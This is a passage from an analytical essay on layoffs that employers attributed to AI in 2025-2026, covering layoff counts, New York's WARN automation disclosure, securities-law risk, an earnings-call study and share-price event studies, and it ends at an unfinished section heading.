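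The technology industry's total suggests that many employers gave a new reason for a similar number of cuts. Technology companies announced 171,501 cuts up to the end of October 2026, according to Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (2026), about 30,000 more than in the same months of 2025. Cuts attributed to AI in all industries rose by about 73,000 over that period. Challenger had said in August that AI-related cutting was "limited outside of the Tech sector". If so, technology firms must have blamed AI for tens of thousands of cuts that they would have explained differently a year before.

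That pattern is consistent with AI washing, but also with a real change in the cause of layoffs, because the surplus staff from 2021 were dwindling while AI programming tools improved. The comparison does rule out treating every cut attributed to AI as an additional job loss.

### From technology firms to insurers and soap makers

The November surge came largely from outside the technology industry. Consumer-goods makers announced 16,807 job cuts, their highest monthly figure since at least 2012, and insurers announced a record 5,711. The insurers' previous high was 5,459, in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Technology companies announced 6,949, which was 44% fewer than a year earlier.

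Two common reasons to doubt employers that attribute job cuts to AI are weaker for insurers and consumer-goods makers. These companies are not known for hiring as heavily as technology firms did in 2021, and few of them sell AI, so they gain less from advertising what it can do. But their plans also extend further into the future. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said such companies were tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". Because Procter & Gamble's reduction runs to 2030, most of it has to be based on expectations, whatever the company's tools could do in November 2026.

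Procter & Gamble's plan probably makes up much of Challenger's AI figure for November. Challenger assigns cuts to the place of the layoff or the company's headquarters, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had 15,790 cuts that month, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. The plan would also explain why the AI figure rose more than sixteenfold from October to November, since neither AI tools nor companies' use of them could have changed nearly so fast.

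The job cuts that employers attributed to AI in November equal a little over 1% of the 1.5 to 1.8 million Americans who lose their jobs in a typical month. New weekly claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 even as announced cuts jumped, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

Even honest announcements would not measure AI's effect on employment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) lists three things they miss: positions that a company quietly stops filling, layoffs at a rival that loses business to a more automated competitor, and new jobs that AI creates. Leaving out the first two understates the harm, while leaving out the new jobs makes the net effect look worse than it is.

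### New York's question about automation

The federal WARN Act requires a company with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a layoff if 50 or more people at one site will lose their jobs. It does not generally require the company to give a reason. New York's version covers employers with 50 or more employees (SHRM, *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025). They must normally give 90 days' notice, and a layoff of 25 people can trigger the requirement if they make up a third of the site's staff (Gutstein and Uddin, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025).

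In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul directed the state's labor department to collect information on automation through these notices. Since March 2025 employers have had to answer a checkbox question about "technological innovation or automation". Those that tick it must name the technology, such as AI, robotics or new software.

Lawyers and journalists agree on that phrase but describe the required link to the layoffs differently. According to the National Law Review, employers must state whether technology "contributed to" the layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin write that employers must state whether the job losses "are related to" it, while TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* uses "due to". A firm with several reasons for a layoff might tick a box for contributing causes but not one for the main cause.

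HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported that more than 160 companies had filed notices by February 2026 and none had ticked the box. The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all talked publicly about adopting AI tools. The National Law Review gave the same count a little more than a year after the change and concluded that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or businesses were not reporting it.

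A third possibility is that AI influenced some of the layoffs and the companies still answered truthfully. The question fits realised substitution, where a working system has taken over the job and the employer can name it. It fits an anticipatory cut poorly, because the company may not yet have chosen the system it expects to rely on. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres has not automated those employees' work. The right answer is also unclear if AI made everyone on a team slightly faster and managers dismissed a few of them after a poor quarter.

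Zero out of 160 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 1% of companies had automation to report and all of them answered honestly. The chance that none of 160 would tick the box is 0.99^160, or about 20%. If the rate were 2%, the chance would be about 4%. So the result is hard to reconcile with honest answers and a rate much above 2%, but it is consistent with a rate of 1% or less.

Challenger's AI share for 2025 looks higher than that, at about 5%, but it measures job cuts rather than companies. More than half of the year's AI-attributed cuts came in October, when employers blamed AI for 31,039 job cuts. If a few very large employers announced most of those cuts, the share of companies citing AI could have been far lower than 5%.

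The filings in HR Grapevine's count also all came before March to July 2026, when employers cited AI most heavily, and before that year's improvements in AI agents. They are informative about 2025 but provide little evidence about layoffs in late 2026.

### Who hears the explanation

In August 2026, Andy Challenger said that citing AI as a reason for layoffs can please investors but drive away current and prospective staff. He thought this conflict was why companies' messages had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing it". His explanation works only for firms that care more about investors' reactions than about those of staff. That may be true of a listed company that plans to shrink anyway, but it may not be true of one trying to recruit scarce engineers.

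Citing AI on New York's form brings employers no comparable benefit, because few investors read WARN notices, though journalists, unions and state officials do. In Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), Sarah Rodehorst, who runs the software company, warned of "real reputational risk" in explicitly attributing a layoff to AI. Her company sells services to human-resources departments, so she has an interest in their worries, but the concern is plausible. To suit each audience, the same managers could speak of AI-driven efficiency in a press release and leave the box on the form blank.

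The Montefiore dispute shows a more concrete reason for an employer to avoid the term "AI". The nurses' new contract requires the hospital to meet union leaders if it replaces staff with AI. The union therefore has a reason to use the term, and neither side's label is good evidence of what the software does.

AI had been the leading reason employers gave for job cuts for five months in a row, but it fell to fourth place in August 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026). Cuts that employers attributed to "restructuring", a term that can cover almost anything, rose from 2,815 in July to 16,173 in August.

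The change came partly from a shift in which companies were cutting jobs. Technology companies announced only 6,103 cuts in August, their lowest monthly figure of the year to that point, while food and consumer-goods makers announced large cuts. But when technology cuts rose to 10,799 in September, the number of cuts attributed to AI across all industries barely changed. That number had equalled about 76% of technology cuts from January to July, but fell to 39% from August to October.

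Executives may have become less willing to cite AI after months of criticism, or the companies that cut jobs that autumn may have had other reasons. Monthly totals cannot distinguish between these explanations. The AI figure probably does not closely follow what the technology can do, because AI tools kept improving while the figure collapsed. Much of November's increase came from industries that had seldom cited AI before, so it was not simply a return to the earlier pattern.

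### Disclosure rules

New York was the first US state to ask employers whether layoffs were tied to AI. Bloomberg's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) called the change minimal but symbolically significant. State lawmakers have since proposed going further, according to *New York requires companies to disclose AI role in mass layoffs*. Their bills, still proposals in early 2026, would require companies to estimate each year how many positions they had left unfilled because of automation, and would make eligibility for state grants and tax benefits depend on compliance.

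Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, and how many positions they had left empty. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027.

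Both proposals would cover unfilled positions, which neither Challenger's count nor the WARN notices include. This would be an improvement if AI mostly reduces hiring. But employers would still be reporting on their own motives, and a company could comply by reporting zero without anyone checking the figure. Andy Challenger expected regulation to make companies more careful in their announcements and AI's effect on jobs harder to track. Requiring auditable records of the work AI had taken over would make that effect harder to obscure.

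Britain has long required employers to disclose more about layoffs than the United States has. An employer that proposes at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must give staff representatives its reasons in writing. It must also notify the government on a form that lists new technology among the possible reasons. As in New York, the employer chooses which reason to give.

### The legal risk of a false explanation

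Securities law also prohibits listed companies in the United States from misleading investors about important facts. The main rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements and statements that are misleading because they leave something out. A company violates it only if it acted deliberately or, in most courts, recklessly. The legal risk of a layoff announcement depends on the kind of claim it makes.

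Claims about what AI already does are the riskiest because a court can obtain the records needed to check them, for example when a company says its software handles 60% of customer requests. In January 2025 the SEC issued a cease-and-desist order against Presto Automation, which had claimed that the AI system it sold for taking drive-through orders eliminated the need for human order-takers. People still had to intervene in the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation, corrective steps and financial condition. Like Delphia's, the case concerned a product and not the reason for a layoff, but a false claim that AI had replaced a company's own staff could be checked in the same way.

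Forecasts carry much less legal risk. A 1995 law protects listed companies from private lawsuits over many predictions that turn out wrong, provided the companies attached meaningful warnings or the plaintiffs cannot prove that executives knew the prediction was false. This protection does not apply to SEC enforcement actions, but the SEC would still have to show that the forecast was misleading when the company made it. A company therefore takes little risk in saying "We expect AI to do this work by 2028", even if it privately doubts the prediction.

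A firm's claim that it cut jobs because of AI is false if managers really acted because orders had collapsed. The evidence would be in emails and board papers. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 over pure silence, but can sue over half-truths, which are statements made misleading by what they omit. A firm that announces layoffs without explanation can therefore often keep quiet about weak demand. If it cites AI as the reason and omits the weak demand, it risks a lawsuit.

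Winning such a case would still be hard. Investors who sue have to prove that the false explanation caused their loss, usually by showing that the share price fell when the truth came out. If a company falsely attributed layoffs to AI and its shares fall when it reports poor sales, its lawyers can argue that the poor sales caused the fall. The SEC does not have to prove investors' losses, but it still needs evidence of what managers believed.

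Most American employers can lay people off without giving a reason, and giving a false one is not illegal in itself. But a false reason can become evidence in a discrimination case. If a company tells a 58-year-old developer that AI has made the job unnecessary and then hires a 28-year-old to do it, a jury may infer that the explanation was a pretext for age discrimination.

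## Earnings calls compared with accounts and staffing

Managers of listed companies also talk about AI on earnings calls, the quarterly calls in which they present results and answer analysts' questions. They have the same reasons to make the company look good as in press releases. But the company publishes accounts at about the same time and reports again three months later, so researchers can check whether firms that talk about AI later employ fewer people and, if so, whether their sales also fall.

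### How call transcripts become data

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, the central-bank economists Rice and Guerrini (2026) compared the transcripts of 340,361 earnings calls from 2010 to 2025 with firms' accounts and staffing. They presented their results in June 2026. A draft from March gives more detail on the method, but some of its figures differ from the June ones.

A program first picked out every sentence that contained an AI term, such as "machine learning", "chatbot" or the name of a well-known model. It found about 280,000 sentences in the March draft. Counting them all would exaggerate AI use, because they include a staffing firm's remark that AI is "top of mind for everyone today" and a greeting to investors in SES AI, a battery maker. Rice and Guerrini therefore used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify whether each sentence, read in context with its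 neighbours, showed that the company was using, testing or investing in AI at the time. They counted a statement by the freight company XPO that it had deployed AI models to improve freight flows, but excluded plans more than three months away.

To check the model, the researchers labelled 500 sentences by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs on 87.2%. Agreement was 94% or higher where the model's confidence was highest, but only 71% in one group of positive labels with lower confidence. Even a modest error rate matters because a single positive sentence marks a whole call as positive. In the March draft, the model wrongly labelled as positive about one in five of the sentences that people had rejected. If its errors were independent, a call with three vague remarks about AI would have roughly an even chance of being wrongly counted as AI use.

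Rice and Guerrini reduced this problem by dating a firm's adoption from the first time it had AI-positive calls in two consecutive quarters. By that standard, 2,756 firms adopted AI. When they counted only answers the model gave with at least 90% confidence, the estimated effect on jobs grew, so false positives probably hide part of an effect rather than create one.

These data identify firms that talk about their current use of AI, and most of those firms may never have blamed AI for a layoff. If a manager says that AI will replace 500 people by 2028, the data do not count the company as an adopter on that basis, because the plan is too distant. A company that adds an AI feature to a product it sells does count, even if its staff work the same way as before.

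### Matching adopters with similar firms

AI adopters were larger and growing faster than other firms before they adopted, so comparing the two groups directly is misleading. In the March draft, job growth at adopters was only 0.2 percentage points a year lower than at all other firms, a gap that could easily be chance. When the economists compared adopters with firms that had been similar to them before adoption, the gap was 1.1 points.

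For the June results, Rice and Guerrini estimated how likely each firm was to adopt AI, given its size, profit margins, debt and recent growth. They then paired each adopter with a firm in the same broad sector that had a similar estimated likelihood but never adopted. If the adopter's staff grew by 2% the next year and its partner's by 3%, the gap would be minus one percentage point. They followed the pairs for up to three years after adoption.

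The comparison covers 1,296 pairs and leaves out more than half of the adopters. The results may not apply to firms without a similar firm to compare them with, which could include some of the largest technology companies.

### Jobs and sales before and after ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini estimated the effects separately for the quarters before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in the fourth quarter of 2022, and for those from that quarter on. The table shows how much adopters' yearly growth differed from their partners', in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The last column is calculated from the economists' figures as if the errors in the two periods were independent, which is only roughly true because the same pairs appear in both.

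| Adopters compared with similar firms | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment growth | −0.3 (±0.8) | −0.7 (±0.6) | −0.4 (±1.0) |
| Revenue growth | −1.8 (±1.4) | +0.7 (±1.6) | +2.5 (±2.1) |
| Growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 (±1.3) | +1.6 (±1.7) | +3.0 (±2.1) |

Rice and Guerrini conclude that AI began to substitute for labour after ChatGPT's release. The employment gap is statistically significant only in the later period, but that does not establish that it grew. The estimated gap widened by about 0.4 points, with a margin of error of 1.0, so the change is not statistically significant.

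The change in revenue is clearer. Adopters' sales grew more slowly than their partners' before ChatGPT but kept up afterwards. Growth in revenue per employee improved by 3.0 points, of which better sales account for about 2.5 and slower job growth for only about 0.4. The rise of 1.6 points in the later period is only marginally significant.

The economists interpret the pattern as a "productivity J-curve", in which a firm pays for data, training and reorganisation before it benefits from them. Another possible explanation is that customers began to want AI products. By the end of 2025, only about 20% of the AI-positive cases were solely about internal use, while many of the others included products for customers. A software company that sells more because it added a chatbot will report higher revenue per employee even if AI does none of its employees' work.

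The effect on jobs is also small. A gap of 0.7 percentage points means an adopter with 10,000 staff would employ about 70 fewer people after a year than a similar non-adopter, whereas Snap cut about 16% of its workforce at once. However, an average over more than a thousand firms could hide a few large replacements. The data also stop at the end of 2025, before the AI agents of 2026 could take on much longer programming tasks.

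### Why slower job growth does not settle the cause

In the June results, employment at adopters and their partners had grown at similar rates before adoption. This is evidence against the simplest form of using AI as cover for layoffs, in which a company that is already shrinking starts to talk about AI. But companies plan layoffs before they carry them out. Suppose a board decides to cut a tenth of its staff because orders are weak, and managers praise the company's AI tools on the next two earnings calls before announcing the cuts. The data would show normal job growth, then AI adoption, then a fall in employment, as they would if AI had replaced the workers.

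Rice and Guerrini accept that restructuring plans they cannot observe may explain part of the result. In the March draft, they also suggested that firms facing falling demand might adopt AI as part of wider cost cutting. Matching cannot remove this problem, because two firms with the same past sales can have very different order books.

The draft's breakdown by type of use gives some reason to doubt that AI was mainly replacing workers at the firms that adopted it. Job growth fell by 1.3 points at firms that talked only about AI in their products and by 0.9 points at firms that used it only internally. If replacement explained the slowdown, job growth should have fallen more at the internal users. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't rule out replacement.

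The idea that AI is replacing workers fits US technology firms least well. Averaged over all years, jobs at the adopters among them grew 1.4 percentage points more slowly than at similar firms, but revenue grew 2.4 points more slowly, which looks more like weak business or a costly reorganisation than successful automation. Excluding these firms reduces the overall employment effect from 1.0 to 0.8 points, so the slump in American technology cannot fully explain it.

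The employment effect was largest at medium-sized firms, at 1.9 points. Among the largest firms in the sample it was 0.5 points and not statistically significant. Most of the AI layoffs that make headlines come from large companies, so this research is better evidence about slow growth at smaller firms than about those layoffs.

### Job openings at companies that link AI to staffing

A company that expects AI to save work can stop advertising jobs long before it dismisses anyone. Ronnie Walker, an economist at Goldman Sachs, therefore compared job openings with what managers at nearly all the large US firms in the S&P 500 said on earnings calls about the third quarter of 2025. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* that companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut openings more sharply that year than others. Managers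 attributed just over 15% of the layoffs they discussed to AI, a share that had risen during 2025.

Walker repeated the exercise a quarter later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that openings had fallen over the year by 12% at companies that linked AI to staffing and by 8% across all companies. The 8% includes the first group, so the gap between that group and the rest must have been wider than four points. Walker saw a "nascent reluctance to hire" as managers waited for productivity gains, which would mean that companies cut openings in anticipation of those gains. He still found no significant relationship between AI adoption and the wider labour market.

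Companies that often discussed tariffs on their 2025 calls had also cut job openings unusually sharply. Some managers told investors that they would offset higher costs by hiring less, reducing staff or investing in AI. Such a company could easily be counted both as tariff-affected and as linking AI to staffing, and its openings would fall whether or not the AI worked. Industry also matters, because technology companies talk about AI a lot and many of them overhired in 2021.

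The fall in openings shows that companies linking AI to staffing were hiring less, not just trying to sound modern. But a firm that had lost customers would also advertise fewer jobs, so Walker's results are stronger evidence of a hiring slowdown than of its cause.

### AI roles and total staff numbers

Researchers can also check firms that blamed AI for layoffs by comparing their staff records with those of similar firms, counting AI specialists separately from other staff.

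Growth in AI roles is a better test than a fall in the other jobs, because a company that is rebuilding its workforce around AI should hire AI specialists faster than its peers do. A fall in the other jobs would not be very informative, since these firms were selected for having announced layoffs.

A company can fail this test and still appear to be shifting towards AI. Suppose two firms each have 50 people in AI roles and 950 in other jobs. The first adds 11% to its AI staff and cuts the others by 3%, which raises the AI share of its workforce from 5.0% to 5.7%. The second adds 13% to its AI staff and cuts nobody, which raises its AI share to 5.6%. The shares are almost the same, although the first firm added fewer AI staff. Its managers could still truthfully say on an earnings call that AI staff were a growing part of the company.

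Slow growth in AI roles is still consistent with some explanations for the job cuts. A company can replace its support workers with an AI customer-service agent bought from a supplier, without hiring any specialists. A company that cuts jobs to pay for chips and data centres may also need few new people. And a count of AI roles could miss a developer who supervises AI agents all day but still has the job title "software engineer".

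Companies that adopt AI do not generally shrink. Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (2026) reports that adopters are still adding staff, while demand falls for some of the roles most exposed to AI. This is consistent with Rice and Guerrini, who found that adopters' employment grew more slowly than it otherwise might have. Adopters also tend to be companies that were already growing quickly.

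Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also mislead because adopters "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters", as Erik Brynjolfsson noted in a reply to a study by the payments company Ramp, quoted in Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026). If an adopter wins a contract from its matched partner and hires five people to serve it, and the partner dismisses five, the comparison shows a gap of ten jobs in the adopter's favour although total employment has not changed. Matching on past size and growth makes this problem worse if it pairs direct competitors. Gains in market share could also hide job losses, because an adopter that automates some work may need the workers who did it to serve its new customers.

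### AI talk compared with AI spending

What managers say can be checked against spending as well as staff numbers. Researchers studying Chinese listed companies have looked for gaps between what a company says about AI and the resources it puts into it. Wen and Guo take this approach when they look for evidence that is hard to fake.

A simple version of the comparison ranks companies once by how much they talk about AI and once by how much they spend on it relative to their sales. If a company ranks 10th out of 100 for talk and 80th for spending, the gap of 70 places suggests that it talks about AI more than its investment warrants. A general increase in AI talk does not move any company up the list, because companies are ranked against each other.

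Comparing how firms rank for AI talk and for AI spending will make some companies look guilty even if every manager is honest, because some firms must rank higher for talk than for spending unless the two rankings are identical. The comparison can identify companies that deserve a closer look, but it cannot show how common exaggeration is. Accounts also seldom list AI spending separately, and a subscription to a coding assistant may appear under general software costs.

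For layoffs, the spending check works best on companies that say they are cutting jobs to fund AI. If a company expects to save $100 million a year on wages but its spending on computing equipment, AI services and AI staff barely rises, the money went elsewhere. The check works poorly on companies that say AI has already replaced workers. An efficient company might replace a large support team with an AI service that costs very little, and its low spending would make an honest claim look suspicious.

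On American earnings calls, the gap between how much companies talk about AI and how much they measure its effects is easier to see than the gap between talk and spending. Walker found that 70% of S&P 500 management teams discussed AI on their calls about the last quarter of 2025, and 54% connected it with productivity or efficiency. Only 10% quantified its effect on a particular task, and 1% its effect on earnings, as Lichtenberg reported. Among companies that measured a gain on a task, the median was about 30%, mostly in customer support and software development. Managers choose which results to mention, so that median probably overstates the typical gain. Still, a company that attributes developer layoffs to AI is more credible if it has measured such gains than if it talks only of "AI efficiency".

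### A procedure for checking one company

The same kinds of data can help narrow down why a particular company cut jobs, though the averages above cannot establish the reason. The first step is to check the company's exact words, because summaries often merge claims that AI already does the work, that managers expect it to, and that they need the money for AI. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker*, for example, counts technology layoffs that either the company or the press attributed to AI, whether the aim was to replace people, fund AI or respond to a market that AI had disrupted.

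Some announcements fit none of these claims neatly. The research firm Gartner calls it "repositioning" when companies reorganise around AI, often while hiring AI engineers, salespeople or data-centre staff. Gartner attributed 17% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to repositioning and 7% in the second half, according to CFO Brew's *AI layoffs more about repositioning than replacement*. Such a company may be cutting some workers to pay for others, so its claim is best treated as a funding claim unless managers say that AI has taken over specific work.

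The next check compares the company's revenue growth, profit margin and debt over the one or two years before the cut with those of several companies of similar size in the same business. Falling sales make it more likely that the AI claim is cover for other reasons, but they do not prove it, since companies also reorganise when demand is weak. Healthy sales make cover less likely, though a company may still have too many staff from 2021 or a large loan to repay.

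If a company says AI answers customer queries but dismisses mostly salespeople, the explanation does not fit the layoffs. Job adverts, staff profiles and contracts with outsourcing firms can show whether the posts reappear under another title or in another country. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* (Stan, 2026) reports a Forrester forecast that employers would quietly reverse half of AI layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower wages. A fall in a company's domestic payroll is not enough to show that AI replaced the work, because the work may have moved abroad or to lower-paid staff.

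Output per employee should be checked last, four to eight quarters after the cut. It almost always rises immediately after a layoff, because headcount falls at once while customers with annual contracts keep paying. For the first year, year-over-year growth figures also compare quarters after the cut with quarters before it. In the March draft by Rice and Guerrini, the effect on job growth was still increasing in the third year after adoption, so even eight quarters may be too short to assess a slow reorganisation.

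Revenue per employee is the usual measure because most companies do not publish physical output. It can mislead if prices rise, if the company sells a division, or if contractors do work that employees used to do. A fair headcount therefore includes contractors. The ratio should also be read together with total revenue, since a shrinking company can raise it by dropping its least profitable customers.

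The peers will usually have AI tools too, especially in software. If every company's developers become 20% more productive, comparing the companies will not reveal the gain. A company that does no better than its peers has not shown that AI gave it a special reason to cut jobs, but AI may still have reduced the number of people they all need.

### Three invented companies

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented software companies, each with 1,000 employees and $200 million in annual revenue when it announces layoffs. All three mention AI. The last column shows the average of similar companies that made no such cuts, scaled to the same starting size. The later figures are from eight quarters after the announcement.

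| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about AI | It already answers 60% of support requests | It already lets a smaller team do more | It will soon do routine coding | None |
| Revenue growth in the year before | +7% | −8% | +1% | +6% |
| Profit margin before the cut | 18% | 6% | 13% | 17% |
| Debt before the cut | Low | Large loan due within a year | Low | Low |
| Jobs cut | 100 | 150 | 120 | 0 |
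| Contractors added abroad later | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Later annual revenue | $224 million | $172 million | $212 million | $224 million |
| Later employees and contractors | 900 | 910 | 940 | 1,040 |
| Change in revenue per person | +24% | −5% | +13% | +8% |

Alder has a strong case. It was healthy before the cut, the 100 people it dismissed all answered support requests, and it did not replace them elsewhere. Two years later, its revenue has grown as fast as its peers', but it has 140 fewer people than a typical peer. Customer complaints and cancellations should also be checked, because poor support may take longer than two years to reduce sales.

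Alder must also pay for the AI. If each support worker cost $80,000 a year, cutting the 100 jobs saves $8 million a year. If the AI cost $3 million a year, Alder would be $5 million better off. If it cost $12 million, Alder would be $4 million worse off. The layoffs would then have been a bad decision, even though the company's explanation for them would still be true because AI would be doing the work.

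Birch's announcement sounds much like Alder's, but it gives no figure for how much work AI does. Birch's revenue was falling before the cut, its margin was thin, and it had a loan to repay. Suppose 90 of the 150 dismissed workers were developers on two failing products and the rest were in sales. Within a year, Birch hires 60 contract developers in another country.

If Birch's revenue was still running at $196 million a year in the first quarter after the layoffs, and 850 people remained, revenue per employee had risen by 15%. Managers could have cited that on an earnings call as proof that AI was working. After eight quarters, revenue had dropped to $172 million, and revenue per person, counting the contractors, was 5% lower than at the start. Weak demand and offshoring explain these facts better than AI does. Birch may use coding tools every day, but the evidence does not support its claim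 that they made the layoffs possible.

Cedar is harder to judge. Its sales were still growing, though slowly, and it said only that it expected AI to take over routine coding. Of the 120 people it dismissed, 60 worked on a product that Cedar closed, which was unpopular and brought in $4 million a year. The other 60 were developers on its remaining products. It later hired 60 contractors abroad, some of whom do similar work.

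Cedar's revenue per person has risen by 13%, compared with 8% at its peers, but the difference can be explained by the closure of the unpopular product, so it doesn't support Cedar's forecast. That product employed 6% of the staff and brought in only 2% of the revenue, so closing it would have raised the average by about 4% without any AI. Excluding that effect, Cedar's gain is about 8%, the same as its peers'.

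That does not prove its forecast was false. Cedar had been growing five percentage points a year more slowly than its peers, so matching their productivity gains may be an achievement. AI could have made the remaining developers faster, or a new sales director could have won better customers. The peers' results also vary widely. If their individual gains in revenue per person ranged from 2% to 15%, Cedar's result is unremarkable with or without the adjustment.

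Cedar's hiring of contractors is also ambiguous. It may have hired them because AI failed to do the coding Cedar expected of it, or because AI made new projects worthwhile and foreign developers were cheaper. Records of which tasks the dismissed developers did, and who or what does them now, could distinguish between these explanations. Outsiders rarely have such records, so the public evidence doesn't settle Cedar's case.

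## How share prices respond to layoffs blamed on AI

Investors have no better access to a company's task records than other outsiders do, but they must value its shares on the day it announces a layoff. Their reaction tests an assumption behind much of the criticism, that managers blame AI because investors like to hear it. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* says the stock market rewards layoffs that AI productivity gains make possible, so the heads of technology companies describe their layoffs that way. On average, investors gave no such reward in 2025 and the first half of 2026, although managers may still have hoped for one.

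### How an event study works

An event study separates the part of a share's price change that came from the whole market from the part that came from news about the company. If a share falls by 1% on a day when it would normally have fallen by 3%, investors probably welcomed the news. The difference between the actual and the expected change is the abnormal return:

A = R − (α + βM)

Here R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return that day, and α and β describe how the share usually behaves. In this formula β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, not bargaining power. Farber and Hallock (2008), in *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*, estimated α and β from prices between 60 and 30 trading days before each layoff announcement, so that the layoff would not distort them. They added up the abnormal returns for the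 day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after.

Suppose a software company announces layoffs on a Tuesday, and its earlier prices give α = 0 and β = 1.5.

| Day | Share's return | Market's return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.5% | +0.4% | +0.6% | −0.1% |
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −2.0% | −3.0% | +2.0% |
| Wednesday | +0.9% | +1.0% | +1.5% | −0.6% |
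| Total | +0.4% | −0.6% | −0.9% | +1.3% |

The shares fell on the day of the layoffs, as a newspaper might report, but over the three days they did 1.3% better than expected. Some researchers subtract the market's return instead of estimating an expected return, which would give 1.0% here. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) uses this simpler method to measure reactions to companies' quarterly reports.

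The date used for the announcement also has to be the first day investors could trade on the news. If the company announces its layoffs after the stock exchange closes on Tuesday, the reaction appears in Wednesday's price. If a newspaper revealed the plan a week earlier, most of the reaction came then, and the three-day window misses it.

A single company's result means very little. Three-day abnormal returns around the layoffs that Farber and Hallock studied had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a gain of 1.3% could easily be chance. Averages are more reliable: if the reactions are independent, the margin of error is about 2 points for an average of 25 companies and about half a point for 400.

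### Layoffs and share prices before AI

Farber and Hallock collected 4,273 layoff announcements by large American companies from the 1970 to 1999 issues of the Wall Street Journal. The average share price reaction was −0.59% in the 1970s, −0.24% in the 1980s and −0.06% in the 1990s, when it was indistinguishable from zero. The reaction also depended on the reason the company gave.

| Stated reason | Share of layoffs, 1970s | Average abnormal return, 1970s | Share of layoffs, 1990s | Average abnormal return, 1990s |
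|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump in demand | 47% | −0.86% | 31% | −0.41% |
| Reorganisation | 9% | −0.11% | 24% | +0.20% |
| Cost issues | 14% | −0.87% | 22% | +0.29% |
| Plant closing | 8% | −0.04% | 8% | −1.50% |

Investors reacted less negatively to layoffs over the decades, as companies cited weak demand less often and reorganisation more often. Farber and Hallock calculated that this change in stated reasons accounted for only about 15% of the improvement. Most of it came from milder reactions to the same reasons. They also tested industry, the size of the layoff and the type of worker, but could not explain the rest.

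Share prices did about half a percentage point better after layoffs attributed to reorganisation than after those attributed to weak demand, after controlling for the decade and other company news. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $50 million. This is a small but real incentive to choose the better-sounding reason, though the wording may not have caused the difference. Companies that cited weak demand mostly did have weak demand, and investors would have marked down their shares for it whatever reason they gave.

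Outside manufacturing, the average reaction was close to zero in all three decades, so one would expect a reaction near zero to layoffs at a software company or a bank even if it never mentioned AI. Farber and Hallock had thought that investors might learn less from a layoff in a slump, because so many firms were cutting jobs, but they found no sign that the average reaction varied with the unemployment rate.

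An average near zero can also hide large reactions in both directions. *Competitors' stock price reaction to mass layoff announcements*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that 40% to 50% of companies announcing layoffs saw their shares rise. It also found that investors mostly treated a layoff as news about the whole industry, so rivals' shares tended to move the same way. The measured reaction can therefore depend on the benchmark. If one software company's layoffs make investors nervous about all software companies, its shares may fall relative to the whole market but not relative to its rivals' shares.

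### Goldman Sachs on the layoffs of 2025

In December 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts linked recent layoff announcements to share prices and company accounts. Most of the increase in announcements came from companies that gave what the bank called "benign" reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation, but their shares still fell. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reported an average fall of 2% and a harsher reaction to companies that cited restructuring.

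This reverses the older ranking, in which reorganisation was one of the better reasons a company could give. The analysts concluded that investors did not believe the explanations, and they found some support for this in the companies' accounts. At companies that had announced layoffs, capital spending, debt and interest costs grew faster that year than at others in the same industries, and profits grew more slowly. The analysts wrote that the cuts "might have actually been driven by more concerning reasons", such as the need to offset rising interest costs and falling profitability.

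That is good evidence that these were not mostly thriving companies that no longer needed the staff. It is weaker evidence that they used AI as cover for financial trouble, because a company that borrows to build data centres and lays off staff to help pay for them will have accounts much like those of a company in trouble. Its capital spending, debt and interest will also grow faster, and the interest and the depreciation of the equipment will hold back its profits. Knowing what the capital spending bought would help to distinguish the two kinds of company, but an average across industries leaves that out.

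The comparison of accounts also covered companies that had announced layoffs for any reason, so it does not show that those citing automation were the weak ones. Clifford does not give the number of companies or the period over which the shares fell, and both are needed to judge whether the fall could be due to chance. If share price responses varied as much as Farber and Hallock found, a 2% fall over three days would need a sample of about 25 companies to be distinguishable from chance.

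Investors were also judging the AI tools of 2025, when they had reason to doubt that a company could replace a developer with software. That doubt would be less reasonable about a layoff in late 2026.

### Mark Ma's study of AI layoffs

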